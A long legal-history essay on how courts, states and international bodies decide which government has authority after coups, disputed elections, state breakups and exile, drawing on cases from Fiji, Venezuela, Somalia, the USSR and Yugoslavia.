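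Fiji's Court of Appeal applied the stricter test to a regime that was still in office. In May 2000 gunmen took the prime minister and other members of parliament hostage. The military commander, Frank Bainimarama, announced that he had abrogated the 1997 constitution, and an interim civilian government followed. Chandrika Prasad, a farmer, sued. In *Republic of Fiji v. Prasad* (2001), the court required the interim government to prove both that it was in effective control and that the people had accepted it. The court held that the government had failed to do so and that the constitution was therefore still in force. The authorities did not defy the judgment, and the country held an election under that constitution later that year.

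### What the courts accepted as proof

Mahmud found that courts had validated every usurper regime that was in power at the time of the ruling, with one exception. The thirteen cases come from eleven jurisdictions in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean and the Mediterranean. In four of them, from Ghana, Pakistan, Cyprus and Grenada, the regime had already fallen. A fifth, from the South African homeland of Bophuthatswana, was a treason trial after South African troops had put down a coup. The finding therefore rests on eight cases about sitting regimes, and courts inside the country validated the regime in seven of them. Even that count slightly overstates the usurpers' success, because the first Rhodesian judges upheld the regime's measures while calling the government unlawful.

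Nigeria's Supreme Court was the exception. In April 1970, in *Lakanmi v. Attorney-General*, it struck down a military decree that confiscated the assets of named officials. It reasoned that civilian ministers had temporarily handed power to the army in 1966, so the army was still bound by the constitution. Fifteen days later the government decreed that the events of 1966 had been a revolution and that the judgment was void. The Court deferred to the government in its next case on the subject.

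Courts that found a regime effective relied on weak evidence or, in Munir's case, cited none. In Lesotho the attorney-general swore that the government was in control and that people obeyed its laws. In Transkei, another South African homeland, the deposed prime minister pointed to strikes by nurses and postal workers as a sign that people had not accepted the regime, but the judges preferred affidavits from the heads of government departments, who reported no opposition. When there were no affidavits, courts often took judicial notice of the facts, meaning they treated them as too well known to need proof.

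Nearly all of this testimony came from people whose jobs depended on the usurper. A department head in Transkei would have been unlikely to swear that his staff were ignoring the new government. A payments system that looked for signs of control in ministry records and official statements would rely on evidence from much the same people.

Later cases do not show that courts have become much stronger. In April 2009 Fiji's Court of Appeal held in *Qarase v. Bainimarama* that the government installed after a second coup, in 2006, was unlawful. The next day the president announced that he had abrogated the constitution and dismissed all the judges. Judges had also ruled against a regime in office in 2001, and the main difference was that those in power chose to comply that time.

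Courts have also begun to intervene before a new government takes office, helping to determine who will hold power rather than assessing how firmly someone already holds it. When Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh on 5 August 2024, the constitution no longer provided for a caretaker government. The president asked the Supreme Court for an opinion, and on 8 August it advised that he could appoint an interim government. Muhammad Yunus took the oath that evening. Two days later the chief justice resigned under pressure from student protesters. In October 2025, after Madagascar's president had fled, the High Constitutional Court invited Colonel Michael Randrianirina to act as head of state. That same day he announced the suspension of several institutions, including the court, but three days later he took his oath before it.

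### Four things a judge can do

Mahmud considers four options for a judge after a coup and thinks validating the coup is the worst. Validation encourages future plotters by showing them that the courts will support a coup if it succeeds, and it presents a political choice as a finding of fact.

A judge can instead hold to the old constitution and declare the coup illegal. This position is consistent and may deter some officers. But a regime with an army can ignore the judgment or appoint new judges, as the governments of Nigeria and Fiji did. Mahmud also doubts that judges can honestly claim to sit under the old constitution when the new rulers' police enforce their orders.

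Judges can avoid that difficulty by resigning. Fiji's Supreme Court judges left in 1987 after refusing to transfer their allegiance to the leaders of a coup. Kirkby reports that in the debates of the 1960s and 1970s, some scholars urged judges either to resign or to defend their political choice openly. But resigning lets the usurper choose their replacements, and citizens lose whatever protection the old judges could still have given them.

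Mahmud prefers that judges decline to decide whether a regime deserves obedience or whether its whole legal order is valid. On this argument, a court can't answer the first question because it is political and moral, or the second because no higher law remains after a successful coup to test the legal order against. Mahmud would have judges stay in office and go on reviewing the regime's particular acts.

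The model for these cases is *Luther v. Borden*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1849. In 1842 Rhode Island still governed itself under a royal charter of 1663 that kept many men from voting. Reformers adopted their own constitution and elected Thomas Dorr governor, so the state had two governments. The charter government declared martial law, and its militiamen, among them Luther Borden, broke into the house of Martin Luther, a Dorr supporter. Luther sued Borden for trespass. If Dorr's government was the lawful one, Borden had no authority to enter.

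The Court refused to say which government had been lawful. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that the political branches had to decide this, and the president had already offered the charter government military support. Taney also worried that juries in different cases would reach different conclusions. He reasoned that if a state court found that its own government had been displaced, it would also be finding that it was no longer a court.

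But Taney could defer to a president whose office was not in dispute. After a national coup, the only executive a court can defer to is usually the usurper. Declining to decide also favors one side in practice. Borden won his case because the Court left the charter government's authority undisturbed. Mahmud accepts that judges who remain in office must at least acknowledge that the new regime holds power in fact. In Uganda, a court that declined to say which constitution was in force would still have had to decide whether to release Matovu.

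## How states and foreign courts decide who speaks for a country

A London judge deciding which of two governments speaks for a foreign country is in a safer position than the judges in Uganda or Pakistan were. Neither claimant can dismiss her, and her own government, whose authority nobody disputes, can tell her which one it recognizes. But a judge in Moscow would defer to the Russian government, and governments have never agreed on what entitles a regime to recognition.

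### The debts of a fallen usurper

In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the armed forces to overthrow President Alfredo González, saying that González was seeking re-election in breach of the constitution. Tinoco held a presidential election, won it by about 61,000 votes to 259, and replaced the 1871 constitution with his own. In August 1919, after months of unrest, he resigned and left for Europe. The restored government then passed a law annulling every contract his executive had made with private persons, along with the 1,000-colón banknotes he had issued in his last summer in power.

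The Royal Bank of Canada held 998 of those notes, and a British-owned oil company had a concession to explore half the country. Britain took up both claims and agreed with Costa Rica to let William Howard Taft, chief justice of the United States, decide them alone. Lawyers call the case the Tinoco arbitration, and its text appears in the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923).

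Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had ruled in violation of the constitution, so his contracts were not binding. Taft thought it made no sense to require a revolutionary government to obey the constitution it had overthrown. He started from the principle that a state continues through changes of government and must honor what each government agreed to. He therefore had to decide whether Tinoco's regime had been Costa Rica's government. He treated this as a question of fact, asking whether the regime had really established itself, with "no opposing force assuming to be a government in its place". Even the official committee that wanted Tinoco indicted had written of his election that, "sad to relate, the country applauded!" For two years the courts had sat, the legislature had passed laws, and nobody else in the country had claimed to govern.

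Munir had reasoned in much the same way in *Dosso*, but he ruled twenty days after the coup, while Taft was judging a regime that had lasted more than two years and had already fallen. Tinoco also had no rival inside Costa Rica for most of that time, so the Tinoco award is less helpful where two bodies both claim to govern, as in Venezuela.

Costa Rica also argued that Britain itself had refused to recognize Tinoco. Twenty states had recognized him, but the United States, Britain, France and Italy had not. Taft agreed that a refusal is usually evidence that a regime lacks control, but he considered it weak evidence here because these states had objected to how Tinoco gained power. Two weeks after the coup, the United States had announced that it would recognize only a government elected by legal and constitutional means, and its wartime allies had probably followed its lead. Taft also let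 Britain change its position, because Costa Rica had not relied on the earlier one to its detriment.

Counts of recognitions need careful interpretation, because two foreign ministries may agree on all the facts about a regime's control and still disagree about whether to recognize it.

Britain won these arguments but lost most of the case. The bank had paid out $200,000 for the notes it held. Half went to Tinoco for his "approaching trip abroad", and half went to his brother as four years' advance salary and expenses as minister to Italy. Taft held that the bank must have known the regime was about to fall and that the money was not for legitimate government use. He awarded the bank only a mortgage that Costa Rica had since obtained on the brother's estate. The oil concession failed because only the Chamber of Deputies had approved it. It contained tax exemptions, which under Tinoco's own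 constitution needed the approval of both chambers sitting together.

Effective control thus allowed Tinoco to bind the state, but only through acts that served a public purpose and complied with his own law. A payments system that carried out any order from whoever was in control would have sent the brothers the $200,000.

### What different governments look for

Washington's policy toward Tinoco resembled a 1907 proposal by Carlos Tobar, a former foreign minister of Ecuador. Tobar wanted American states to refuse recognition to governments that came from revolutions until they had gained a constitutional basis. Five Central American republics adopted the idea in a treaty that December, agreeing not to recognize any such government until freely elected representatives had "reorganized the country in constitutional form".

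Tinoco's lopsided election exposed a weakness in the Tobar doctrine, which is that a usurper can satisfy a rule requiring an election by organizing the vote himself. Taft wrote that every signatory except Nicaragua had accepted that Tinoco met the treaty's condition, and had recognized him after the election and the new constitution. Taft overstated this, since his own list of recognitions omits Honduras and dates Guatemala's to eleven days before the constitution.

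In 1930 Mexico's foreign secretary, Genaro Estrada, rejected the practice of recognizing governments. He considered it insulting for foreigners to rule on whether another country's government was legitimate. Under the Estrada doctrine, Mexico would simply keep its diplomats in place or withdraw them.

Britain moved in the same direction fifty years later. People had kept mistaking recognition under its 1951 policy for approval, so in April 1980 the foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, announced that Britain would recognize only states. It would decide how to deal with a new regime by assessing whether it could control the territory by itself and seemed likely to go on doing so. The test was still effective control, but Britain would no longer announce the result. Another minister told Parliament that people could infer the government's attitude from its dealings with the regime.

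The African Union applies a democratic test. Its 2007 charter on democracy, elections and governance, in force since 2012, lists five unconstitutional ways to gain or keep power: a coup, an intervention by mercenaries, a takeover by rebels, an incumbent's refusal to leave after losing an election, and a change to the constitution that infringes the principles of democratic change of government. A test based only on who controls the country would miss the last two, because the same people remain in charge.

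The charter also bars those who carried out a coup from standing in the election that restores constitutional order, a rule that would have barred Tinoco from running. The Union has not kept to this rule. It suspended Egypt in 2013 and readmitted it in 2014, after Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, who had led the coup, won the presidency. It readmitted Gabon in 2025, after the general who had seized power won an election. The Union has enforced its rules mainly against soldiers and has generally not penalized presidents who amended constitutions to stay in office.

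Democratic tests are generally better at ruling out a claimant than at identifying a replacement. In October 2025, the African Union suspended Madagascar the day after the country's constitutional court invited Colonel Randrianirina to act as head of state. The suspension excluded the state from the Union's activities but did not name another government, so it gave officials in Madagascar little guidance on whom to obey.

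### The case for control and the case for legitimacy

Brad Roth's *Governmental Illegitimacy in International Law* (1999) contains perhaps the best defense of effective control. Roth argues that states disagree deeply about what makes a government legitimate but have agreed to treat one another as equals. A population's acquiescence is imperfect evidence of what it wants, but it is usually better evidence than a foreign minister's opinion. Recognizing the wrong government is also dangerous, because a recognized government can invite foreign troops into the country. Roth therefore presumes that a government in control speaks for the country, unless the people have plainly rejected it. This happened in Haiti, where the army overthrew Jean-Bertrand Aristide nine months after he won an internationally monitored election by a wide margin in December 1990.

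Thomas Franck argued in "The Emerging Right to Democratic Governance" (1992) that governments increasingly needed free elections to be accepted abroad. He thought human rights treaties and election monitoring were turning this into a common standard, so that legitimacy no longer had to be judged at the whim of a single state. Haiti's case partly supports his argument. Delegates of the ousted president, Aristide, kept the country's seat at the United Nations during the three years of army rule, and he returned to office in 1994. But American troops were on their way when the generals agreed to leave, and few ousted presidents can count on foreign military support.

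Jean d'Aspremont, in "Legitimacy of Governments in the Age of Democracy" (2006), distinguished legitimacy of origin, which depends on how a government gained power, from legitimacy of exercise, which depends on how it uses that power. He thought that elections had become the main test of origin after the Cold War, but that each state still applied it at its own discretion. Alan Duncan appealed to both kinds of legitimacy when he defended recognizing Guaidó, citing first the Venezuelan constitution and then Maduro's repression. The two can conflict, as when an elected government persecutes its opponents, and a state can then choose the test that favors its ally.

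Roth's presumption seems the better rule for an agent inside the country, where a government without control cannot keep order or run hospitals. It is less compelling for property abroad, because a claimant can instruct a bank in London without holding any territory. A bank that pays whoever holds the capital city also gives plotters another reason to seize it.

### Thirty-one tonnes of gold

After the two Venezuelan boards sent conflicting instructions, the English judge handling the Deutsche Bank case wrote to the foreign secretary in February 2020 to ask whom Britain recognized as Venezuela's head of state and head of government. The reply in March quoted the 2019 statement recognizing Guaidó as interim president "until credible presidential elections can be held". Under what lawyers call the one voice principle, no party could then bring evidence to contradict the reply.

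This principle can reverse the outcome of a case even when the underlying facts have not changed. In the 1921 case about property seized by the Soviet government, the trial judge refused to give effect to the seizure because Britain had not recognized the Soviets. Before the appeal, the Foreign Office certified that Britain now did, and the higher court held that the seizure was the act of a sovereign state.

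Britain's conduct toward Venezuela did not match its statement recognizing Guaidó as interim president. Its ambassador stayed in Caracas, Maduro's ambassador stayed in London, and Britain refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative. The Court of Appeal thought this conduct made the statement ambiguous, but the UK Supreme Court held that judges could look only at the statement's words and, if those were unclear, should write to the government again.

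When a British minister has stated who governs a country, English courts apply that decision. Under the 1980 policy, ministers normally make no statement, and judges must decide for themselves. They are not allowed to infer recognition from the British government's dealings. Instead, they use factors from a case that arose out of Somalia's collapse, chiefly how much of the territory a body controls.

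Establishing who was president did not settle who ran the central bank, because Guaidó had appointed his board under a statute that Venezuela's highest court had annulled. His board argued that English courts had to accept the appointments because they do not normally question what a foreign government does within its own territory. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that an English court does not interfere in a foreign country's affairs by following that country's own courts. English courts could therefore give effect to the annulment in principle, but not if the Venezuelan judges had based it on the view that Guaidó was not president, because that would contradict the UK government's recognition of him.

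The Commercial Court refused to recognize the Venezuelan judgments in 2022, and the Court of Appeal agreed in June 2023. Deka Chambers' *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised* (2023) explains that the appeal judges considered whom Britain had recognized around the time of those judgments. The date was crucial because Britain no longer recognized Guaidó by June 2023. The opposition's assembly had voted in December 2022 to end his interim presidency, and Britain acknowledged the change in January. The European Union had stopped recognizing him two years earlier because he had lost his post as head of the assembly, according to Labour Hub's *Britain’s colonial theft of Venezuela’s gold continues* (2026), a campaigning article that favors returning the gold. Although the board Guaidó had appointed won in court, the gold stayed where it was.

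American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as interim president. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that his government had regarded Maduro as illegitimate and would "shed no tears" (UK government, *PM statement on Venezuela*, 2026). But Britain did not recognize Rodríguez either, and the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, acknowledged that the Bank of England would therefore probably keep withholding Venezuela's gold (City AM, *Future of Bank of England's Venezuelan gold back in spotlight*). She also told Parliament that there were "independent decisions for the Bank of England to take" (Fox News, *World leaders criticize US capture of Nicolas Maduro*).

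Two earthquakes in June made Venezuela's need for the money urgent and brought the rivals together. On 12 August, in talks backed by the United States, the interim government and opposition figures agreed to "concentrate efforts" on recovering the reserves, according to Central Banking's *Venezuela seeks gold return from BoE for earthquake recovery*. An agreement like this could spare a bank from deciding which of two claimants has authority, because both could sign the same instruction. An opposition delegate expected the money to pass through American accounts under agreed oversight, according to IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026). In September, The Express Tribune's *Venezuela nears deal to move $4b gold reserve to New York* (2026) relayed a report that a deal was close.

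The gold had not been released by the end of October, when Rodríguez ordered her foreign ministry and attorney general to begin proceedings to recover it, De La Cruz (2026) reported for Venezuelan state radio in *Venezuela demands to the Bank of England the return of gold reserves*. The British government had earlier pointed to the Bank of England, but in December it replied that it could not intervene and referred both camps to the courts, according to Martinez (2026) in *UK Leaves Venezuela Gold Fight to Courts*. In 2020 the bank had asked the courts whom to obey, and the courts had relied on the government's answer.

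### A seat at the United Nations

The United Nations does not recognize governments, but it has to decide who occupies each country's seat. Delegates to the General Assembly present credentials signed by their head of state, head of government or foreign minister. The Credentials Committee, made up of nine states that by custom include China, Russia and the United States, examines the credentials and reports to the Assembly, which makes the final decision. Usually the committee only checks that the papers are in order.

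When two governments submit credentials for the same UN seat, the Credentials Committee has little to guide it. Under a 1950 resolution, UN bodies should consider the purposes of the Charter and the circumstances of each case, criteria that could support almost any answer. The committee prefers to act by consensus, so it tends to postpone the decision when its members disagree.

Under the Assembly's rules, a delegate whose right to sit is challenged keeps the seat provisionally, with full rights, until the Assembly decides. So if the committee keeps deferring its recommendation, the envoy already in place can stay indefinitely.

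The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. The next month they asked the UN to accept their spokesman Suhail Shaheen as ambassador in place of Ghulam Isaczai, whom the ousted president had appointed. The UN's credentials committee deferred the question that December and again in later years. Isaczai soon left, but another diplomat from the old republic's mission took charge, so the republic kept Afghanistan's seat after losing all its territory. During the Taliban's first period in power, the government they had driven from Kabul in 1996 also kept the seat for five years. Myanmar's ambassador, who opposes the generals who seized power there in 2021, has kept his seat too.

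Deferring the decision keeps a usurper from easily gaining the seat, and it spares the committee from endorsing either side. But the committee has no deadline to decide, and the rule protects whoever already holds the seat, even a usurper's envoy who took it before anyone objected.

### When recognizers disagree

On 3 July 2025 Russia became the first country to recognize the Taliban government, and a Taliban ambassador now represents Afghanistan in Moscow. China had accepted a Taliban ambassador in January 2024 without announcing that it recognized the government. A diplomat of the fallen republic, meanwhile, was still representing Afghanistan at the United Nations.

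Recognition procedures can fail to produce a single answer even when everyone follows them correctly, because each state decides for itself, its courts defer to that decision, and no higher body reconciles the results. In 2020 Britain recognized Guaidó as president of Venezuela, while Russia dealt with Maduro as president and Maduro's ambassador held the country's seat at the UN. The English judges decided only whom Britain recognized, a narrower question than who governed Venezuela.

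An instruction to obey "the internationally recognized government" is incomplete unless it specifies whose recognition counts, on what date, and perhaps for what purpose, since Britain recognized Guaidó while conducting its diplomacy through Maduro's ambassador. Recognition can also affect who has access to a country's money abroad. After the Taliban takeover, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York held about $7 billion belonging to Afghanistan's central bank. Families of people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001 had won judgments against the Taliban and tried to collect from that money. In February 2023 a federal judge refused to let them, because he would have had to find that the Taliban were Afghanistan's government, and the US Constitution leaves that decision to the president. The Taliban could not withdraw the money either, although they ran the central bank in Kabul.

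## When the state itself splits or stops functioning

All sides in the disputes over Venezuela's gold and Afghanistan's reserves agreed that the country still existed. Officials in Moscow could not assume that about the Soviet Union in December 1991. Even a payments system that serves the state, and not just the current government, can be left with no one to act for if the country breaks up.

Zimmermann and Devaney (2019), in *State Succession in Treaties*, define state succession as "the replacement of one State by another" in responsibility for a territory's foreign relations. A coup, a foreign occupation or the collapse of a government does not replace the state, so the same state continues, with its rights and debts. When part of a country leaves, the rest may be the same state with smaller borders. Lawyers call it the continuing state and the countries that left it successor states.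 If a country dissolves completely, all the states that replace it are successor states.

A continuing state keeps its seats in international organizations and stays bound by all the old treaties except those tied to land it has lost. A successor normally has to apply to the United Nations as a new member. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank usually let it inherit a membership if it meets their conditions, which can include taking on a share of the old state's debts. The law on a successor's treaties is less settled. It can generally join the old state's multilateral treaties by declaration, but Dumberry (2015) argues that a bilateral treaty survives only if both sides agree. Borders fixed by treaty remain in place in every case.

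### Russia takes the Soviet seat

On 8 December 1991 the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus signed an agreement declaring that the Soviet Union no longer existed "as a subject of international law and a geopolitical reality". The text, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Agreements establishing the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1994), bases their authority on their republics' having signed the 1922 treaty that created the Union as founding members. It barred the three republics from applying Soviet law from the moment of signature. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Union's president, was still in office and had not consented to the agreement.

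Eleven republics met in Alma-Ata, Kazakhstan, on 21 December and declared that the Union "ceases to exist". They also decided to support Russia in continuing the Union's membership of the United Nations, including its permanent seat on the Security Council. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, informed the UN by letter, the secretary-general told the member states on 24 December, and Russia took the seat. On 26 December the upper house of the Soviet parliament dissolved the Union. The lower house had no quorum, according to the encyclopedia article *Succession, continuity and legacy of the USSR*.

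The two decisions at Alma-Ata are hard to reconcile, because a state that has ceased to exist cannot also continue as Russia. Zimmermann and Devaney classify the case as a separation, in which the other republics left and Russia remained the same legal person, and note that the International Court of Justice has accepted this. The republics had not described events that way, but their agreement probably mattered more than the theory, since the countries best placed to contest Russia's claim had endorsed it in writing.

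### Who could order a nuclear launch

The Soviet nuclear weapons needed a commander at all times, whereas the Security Council seat could have stood empty for a few months. The strategic weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and the leaders of those four republics signed a separate agreement about them at Alma-Ata. Under it, Russia's president would decide whether to use the weapons until Ukraine and Belarus had got rid of those on their territory. He would need the consent of the other three leaders and would have to follow procedures the four drew up together.

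This agreement would not take effect until 30 days after Russia had received the last of the four states' ratifications. The eleven leaders therefore also signed a short minute that gave Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov command of the armed forces until they had decided how to restructure the forces. They asked for proposals within nine days. Shaposhnikov was already the Soviet defense minister, so officers went on taking orders from the same man. When Gorbachev resigned on 25 December, the launch codes passed to Yeltsin.

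The arrangement held because every republic with a claim to the weapons had named the same commander, so the officers did not have to choose between governments. The other leaders' right to refuse consent was weaker than it looked, because Yeltsin had the codes and the procedures for exercising that right did not exist yet.

Yugoslavia's republics never reached such an agreement about their army. In *Disagreements Over the Definition of State Property in the Process of State Succession of the Former Yugoslavia*, the Croatian lawyer Degan writes that the army fell under the virtual control of the Serbian and Montenegrin members of the federal presidency on 15 May 1991. Over the following year it fought the elected governments of Slovenia, Croatia and Bosnia-Herzegovina. On Degan's account, a soldier who obeyed the federal chain of command was by then serving one side in the break-up.

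### Serbia and Montenegro make the same claim

Slovenia and Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991. Serbia argued that the departing republics had seceded, so Yugoslavia continued without them. Other republics replied that the whole federation was breaking up and that its six republics were equal successors.

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, convened a peace conference that August and set up an arbitration commission to advise it. The commission's members were five presidents of constitutional courts, from France, Germany, Italy, Belgium and Spain. It became known as the Badinter Commission after its French chairman, Robert Badinter. In November the conference's chairman, the former British foreign secretary Lord Carrington, asked the commission which side was right.

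The Commission answered nine days later, in the first of the opinions that Pellet reproduces in *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee* (1992). It treated the existence of a state as a question of fact, which recognition by other states does not change. It held that a federation exists only while its central institutions represent the member republics and hold effective power. By then voters in three republics had backed independence or sovereignty, and the parliament of a fourth had declared sovereignty. The federal bodies, including the presidency and the army, no longer represented the republics, and nobody could enforce a ceasefire. The Commission concluded that Yugoslavia was "in the process of dissolution".

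This test requires more than effective control. A federal government that held the capital and commanded the army would still fail it if the republics no longer took part in governing.

The Commission also had to decide the new states' borders. Serbia asked whether Serbs in Croatia and Bosnia-Herzegovina had a right to self-determination. The Commission held that they had the rights of a minority, but that self-determination could not change the borders existing at independence unless the states concerned agreed. Pellet defends this rule, which began in Latin America's decolonization, as essential to peace. The rule is also practical, because officials can find the border on an existing map, but it left many Serbs in states they had not chosen.

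In April 1992 Serbia and Montenegro formed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia and claimed that it continued the old Yugoslavia. The Arbitration Commission's *Opinion No. 10* (1992) rejected the claim in July and called the federation a new state. That September the UN Security Council's *Resolution 777* (1992) recommended that the federation apply for membership and take no part in the General Assembly. Twelve Council members voted in favor, including Russia, which had taken over the Soviet seat nine months earlier, while China, India and Zimbabwe abstained. The Assembly agreed in its own *Recommendation of the Security Council of 19 September 1992* (1992). The government in Belgrade refused to apply until after President Slobodan Milošević's fall in 2000, when the country joined as a new member.

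The Commission's test does not explain why Russia's claim to continue the old state succeeded and that of Serbia and Montenegro failed. By late December 1991 the Soviet federal institutions had no more power over the republics than Yugoslavia's did, so by that test the Soviet Union had also dissolved, and Russia was one of several successors. Acceptance by others explains both outcomes better. The other Soviet republics supported Russia's claim, while the Security Council's stated reason for rejecting Belgrade's was that the claim had "not been generally accepted". Size may also have mattered, since Russia had about three-quarters of Soviet territory, while Serbia and Montenegro had about two-fifths of Yugoslavia's.

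Woźnica (2025) argues that nobody can assess the Commission's work apart from its political background. The recognition decisions of January 1992 support this. The Commission found that Slovenia and Macedonia met the Community's conditions, had a reservation about minority rights in Croatia, and advised against recognizing Bosnia-Herzegovina before a referendum. The member states recognized Slovenia and Croatia that month, but not Macedonia, because Greece objected to its name.

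### Dividing the property

Czechoslovakia's leaders agreed that neither half would continue the old state, which avoided the question of which one did. In November 1992, the federal parliament passed a law dissolving the federation at the end of the year, so the change had the old state's legal authority and officials knew the date in advance. The Czech Republic and Slovakia each joined the United Nations as a new member. Aust's *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property, Archives and Debts* (2009) reports that they split the common property roughly two to one, in line with their populations.

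That treaty, adopted in 1983, is one of two United Nations attempts to write general rules for succession. The earlier one, adopted in 1978 and in force since 1996, covers treaties. Under it, a former colony is not bound by the old treaties and may choose which to keep, but when any other state splits or dissolves, its treaties continue automatically for each successor. The Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank lists 23 parties under *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties*, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council. The Czech Republic and Slovakia both declared that they would apply the convention to their own break-up, toward any party that accepted the declaration. According to Zimmermann and Devaney, practice after complete dissolutions gives the automatic rule some support, but practice after separations, including South Sudan's in 2011, is too uneven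 to make it binding custom.

States have shown even less interest in the 1983 convention. It needs fifteen parties to enter into force and had seven in March 2026, according to the Centre for International Law in Singapore (CIL, *1983 Vienna Convention on the Succession of States*). The conference that drafted it adopted it by 54 votes to 11, and the United States, Britain, France and West Germany voted against it (United Nations, 1983). Its main principle is that successor states should divide property and debts equitably. Aust, a former British government lawyer, considered this too vague to settle any particular case.

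The Yugoslav successors soon had difficulty applying the 1983 convention. It defines state property as whatever the old state owned under its own law, but Yugoslavia's constitution had placed property in "social ownership", meaning that it belonged to society as a whole, not to the state. The Arbitration Commission's *Opinion No. 14* (1993) offered a simpler rule, under which land and buildings went to the republic where they stood and the successors were to divide the rest by equitable agreement. They reached no agreement while Belgrade insisted that it was still the old Yugoslavia. The five successor states signed one in June 2001, a result that Aust attributes mostly to "old-fashioned horse-trading". The agreement has fifty pages of detailed annexes and does not mention the convention.

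### A cargo of rice

In January 1991, the month Siad Barre fled Mogadishu, the Republic of Somalia bought a shipload of rice for delivery there. Fighting prevented the ship, the *Mary*, from unloading. According to a case note by the London barristers' chambers 7KBW, *“Mary” Aleko Maritime Co. Ltd. v Woodhouse Drake & Carey Suisse S.A.* (1991), someone claiming to be Somalia's head representative at the United Nations told the ship to take the rice to West Africa, and other Somalis challenged the instruction. Because the rice could spoil, an English court had it sold and held the proceeds, about $2.35 million, in its own account.

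The fight over that money led to *Republic of Somalia v. Woodhouse Drake & Carey (Suisse) S.A. and Others* (1992), in the Queen's Bench Division. In July 1991 a conference in Djibouti, attended by six Somali factions and many foreign governments, had named Ali Mahdi Mohammed interim president for two years. His prime minister worked from a hotel in Riyadh because the interim government could not operate in Mogadishu. The interim government's London solicitors asked for the money, saying Somalia urgently needed it to fight famine. After a hearing of about twenty minutes, a judge ordered that the solicitors receive $2 million unless someone showed why they should not.

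Fatuma Isaak Bihi, whom Barre's government had appointed ambassador to the United Nations, objected. She argued that Somalia had no government and that the court should keep the money until the country had one. She did not ask for the money herself. The next judge, Justice Hobhouse, refused to let her join the case because, by her own argument, no existing government had authorized her to represent the country. He examined the objection anyway, because a court holding a foreign state's money should be satisfied that whoever collects it has authority.

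Because Britain had stopped recognizing governments, Hobhouse had to work out his own test. He asked whether the claimant was the state's constitutional government, how much administrative control it had over the territory, how stable that control was, and what dealings it had with the British government. In marginal cases he would also consider how widely other countries recognized it. He reasoned that a constitutional government may keep its status for a time after losing control, but that a new regime has no status until it establishes control.

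The interim government failed on all three main points. The Djibouti agreement had no basis in Somalia's constitution, Ali Mahdi's faction was still fighting a rival for the capital, and Britain was in contact with every faction but treated none as a government. Hobhouse treated the Foreign Office's letters as evidence but not as binding. He concluded that "the Republic of Somalia currently has no government" and kept the money in court. In a later case about Kuwaiti aircraft, English appeal judges approved a passage from his judgment, according to the law-report publisher ICLR.

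The United Nations had been less strict. In January 1992 the Security Council acted on a "request by Somalia" for help, which appears to have come from the prime minister in Riyadh, and the secretary-general addressed Ali Mahdi as interim president. The difference can be defended, because a country loses little if the wrong person requests humanitarian aid but may never recover money paid to the wrong person. Still, the state had bought the rice to feed people, and Hobhouse's caution kept the proceeds in court, where they could not be used for food.

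### Why the state survives

Nobody in the case doubted that the money belonged to the Republic of Somalia. Yet the usual definition of a state, which Hobhouse quoted from a 1933 convention, requires a government as well as a people, a territory and the capacity to deal with other states. If that definition were applied strictly, Somalia would have stopped being a state in 1991.

The consequences of that conclusion are a good reason to resist it. Somalia's property would have had no owner, its creditors would have had no debtor, and its neighbors could have argued that the land was open to whoever took it. A government formed later would have had to found a new state and negotiate for what the old one had owned. Presuming that the state survives preserves its rights until someone can exercise them.

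The Badinter Commission treated the failure of Yugoslavia's federal institutions as evidence that the country was ending, yet Somalia was presumed to continue even though its institutions had failed more completely. The definition of succession suggests a reason for the difference. Other states were forming to take over responsibility for Yugoslavia's territory, but none was forming in most of Somalia. In the northwest, one faction tried to set up a separate state, and Britain declined to recognize it. The presumption that a state continues therefore also weighs against people who break away from a collapsed state and try to govern themselves.

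When a state collapses, it still exists, but nobody can give its agents instructions on its behalf. Hobhouse's order was provisional for that reason. The money was to stay where it was until the court ordered otherwise, and a later government could present better evidence.

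## Governments in exile and claims of continuity

Unlike Somalia in 1991, which had no government that could speak for it, Norway in the summer of 1940 had a government in London. The king and cabinet went on issuing orders from there while German troops held the country. They claimed that a government driven out by force keeps its legal authority, even if it no longer controls any territory. Justice Hobhouse thought such a claim could hold for a time, but some exiles have maintained theirs for half a century.

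Much of a government in exile's power depends on whether other states accept it as legitimate. Talmon (1999) explains in *Who is a legitimate government in exile?* that a government accepted as legitimate can bind its state, dispose of the state's assets abroad and invite foreign troops to retake the country. He counted about seventy-five bodies since 1914 that had claimed to be governments in exile, of which forty-one won recognition from at least one state.

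### Four conditions

Talmon worked out his conditions from the reasons states gave for recognizing some governments in exile and refusing others. One condition is that there must be a state for the government to represent. Neither occupation nor illegal annexation ends a state, so Kuwait's government kept its position after Iraq claimed to annex the country in August 1990. The Dalai Lama's government does not meet this condition because other governments regard Tibet as part of China.

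The exiles must also represent the country's people. This is hard to check during an occupation, so the burden of proof matters. Other states presume that a government that held office before the invasion is representative, even if it was a dictatorship, as Greece's was in 1941. A body formed in exile has to show that it has support. The United States turned down the Korean Provisional Government in 1945 because it had never administered any part of Korea and did not seem to represent Koreans at home.

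Another condition is independence from the host country, though states have required little of it. The Czechoslovak government in London depended on British credit and needed the British Treasury's approval for each mission it sent abroad, but Talmon still counts it as independent. He does not say the same of the French delegation under Marshal Pétain that Germany housed at Sigmaringen in 1944.

The last condition is that the rulers in the capital owe their position to a breach of international law, usually an invasion. This condition explains why the doctrine exists. Lawyers cite the maxim *ex injuria jus non oritur*, meaning that a wrong does not create rights. If an invader could acquire the right to speak for a country by conquering it, the ban on conquest would lose much of its force.

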